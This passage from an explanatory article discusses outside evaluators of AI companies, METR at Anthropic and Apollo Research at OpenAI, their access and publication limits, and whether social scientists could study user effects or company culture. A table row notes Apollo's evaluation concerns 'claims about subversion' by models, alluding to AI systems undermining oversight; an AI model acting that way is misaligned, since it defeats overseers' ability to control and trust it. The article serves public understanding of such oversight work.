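| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic showed METR internal data | How far AI was speeding up research | METR, with heavy redactions | Anthropic promised its own report and new safety steps |
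| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI provides selected models and records | Four agreed claims about subversion | Apollo, with redactions and limits on what staff say | Two reports planned |

### Are any of the evaluators social scientists?

Probably few, if any, of these outside researchers are social scientists. The tasks announced so far concern model behaviour, safeguards, monitoring, and biological and chemical weapons, and none is about how people use AI or how it affects work. NDTV doesn't name the six METR staff at Anthropic, so Cunningham could be one of them. The open letter calls for companies to bring in different viewpoints and areas of expertise, but also for each evaluating organisation to have "deep relevant technical expertise".

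Even METR, the evaluator with the best access, would struggle to study users because Anthropic doesn't let it see customer data. An outside psychologist who wanted to know whether Claude makes lonely people lonelier would find the Societal Impacts team's tools more useful than METR's access.

A social scientist could be more useful studying the company itself. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects evaluators to follow the decisions behind its models, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Viseu did similar work at Cornell, as did the twelve-week visitors to university laboratories. An engineer can look up whether someone ran a test, but finding out why everyone stopped worrying about the result takes a different skill. The board investigating the Columbia shuttle accident needed to find out why people at NASA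 had stopped worrying about the foam.

OpenAI's rules would make that kind of research very difficult. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An engineer can often find the same fact in a log, but a sociologist's main evidence is usually what people say. If six employees told her that they had stopped reporting a problem because their manager disliked delays, no log would show this, and OpenAI would have to confirm it before she could publish it.

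Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. He has a grievance, and his colleagues' fears are hard to check from outside. But an interviewer arriving at OpenAI the following month would have found it hard to convince employees that they could safely answer honestly.
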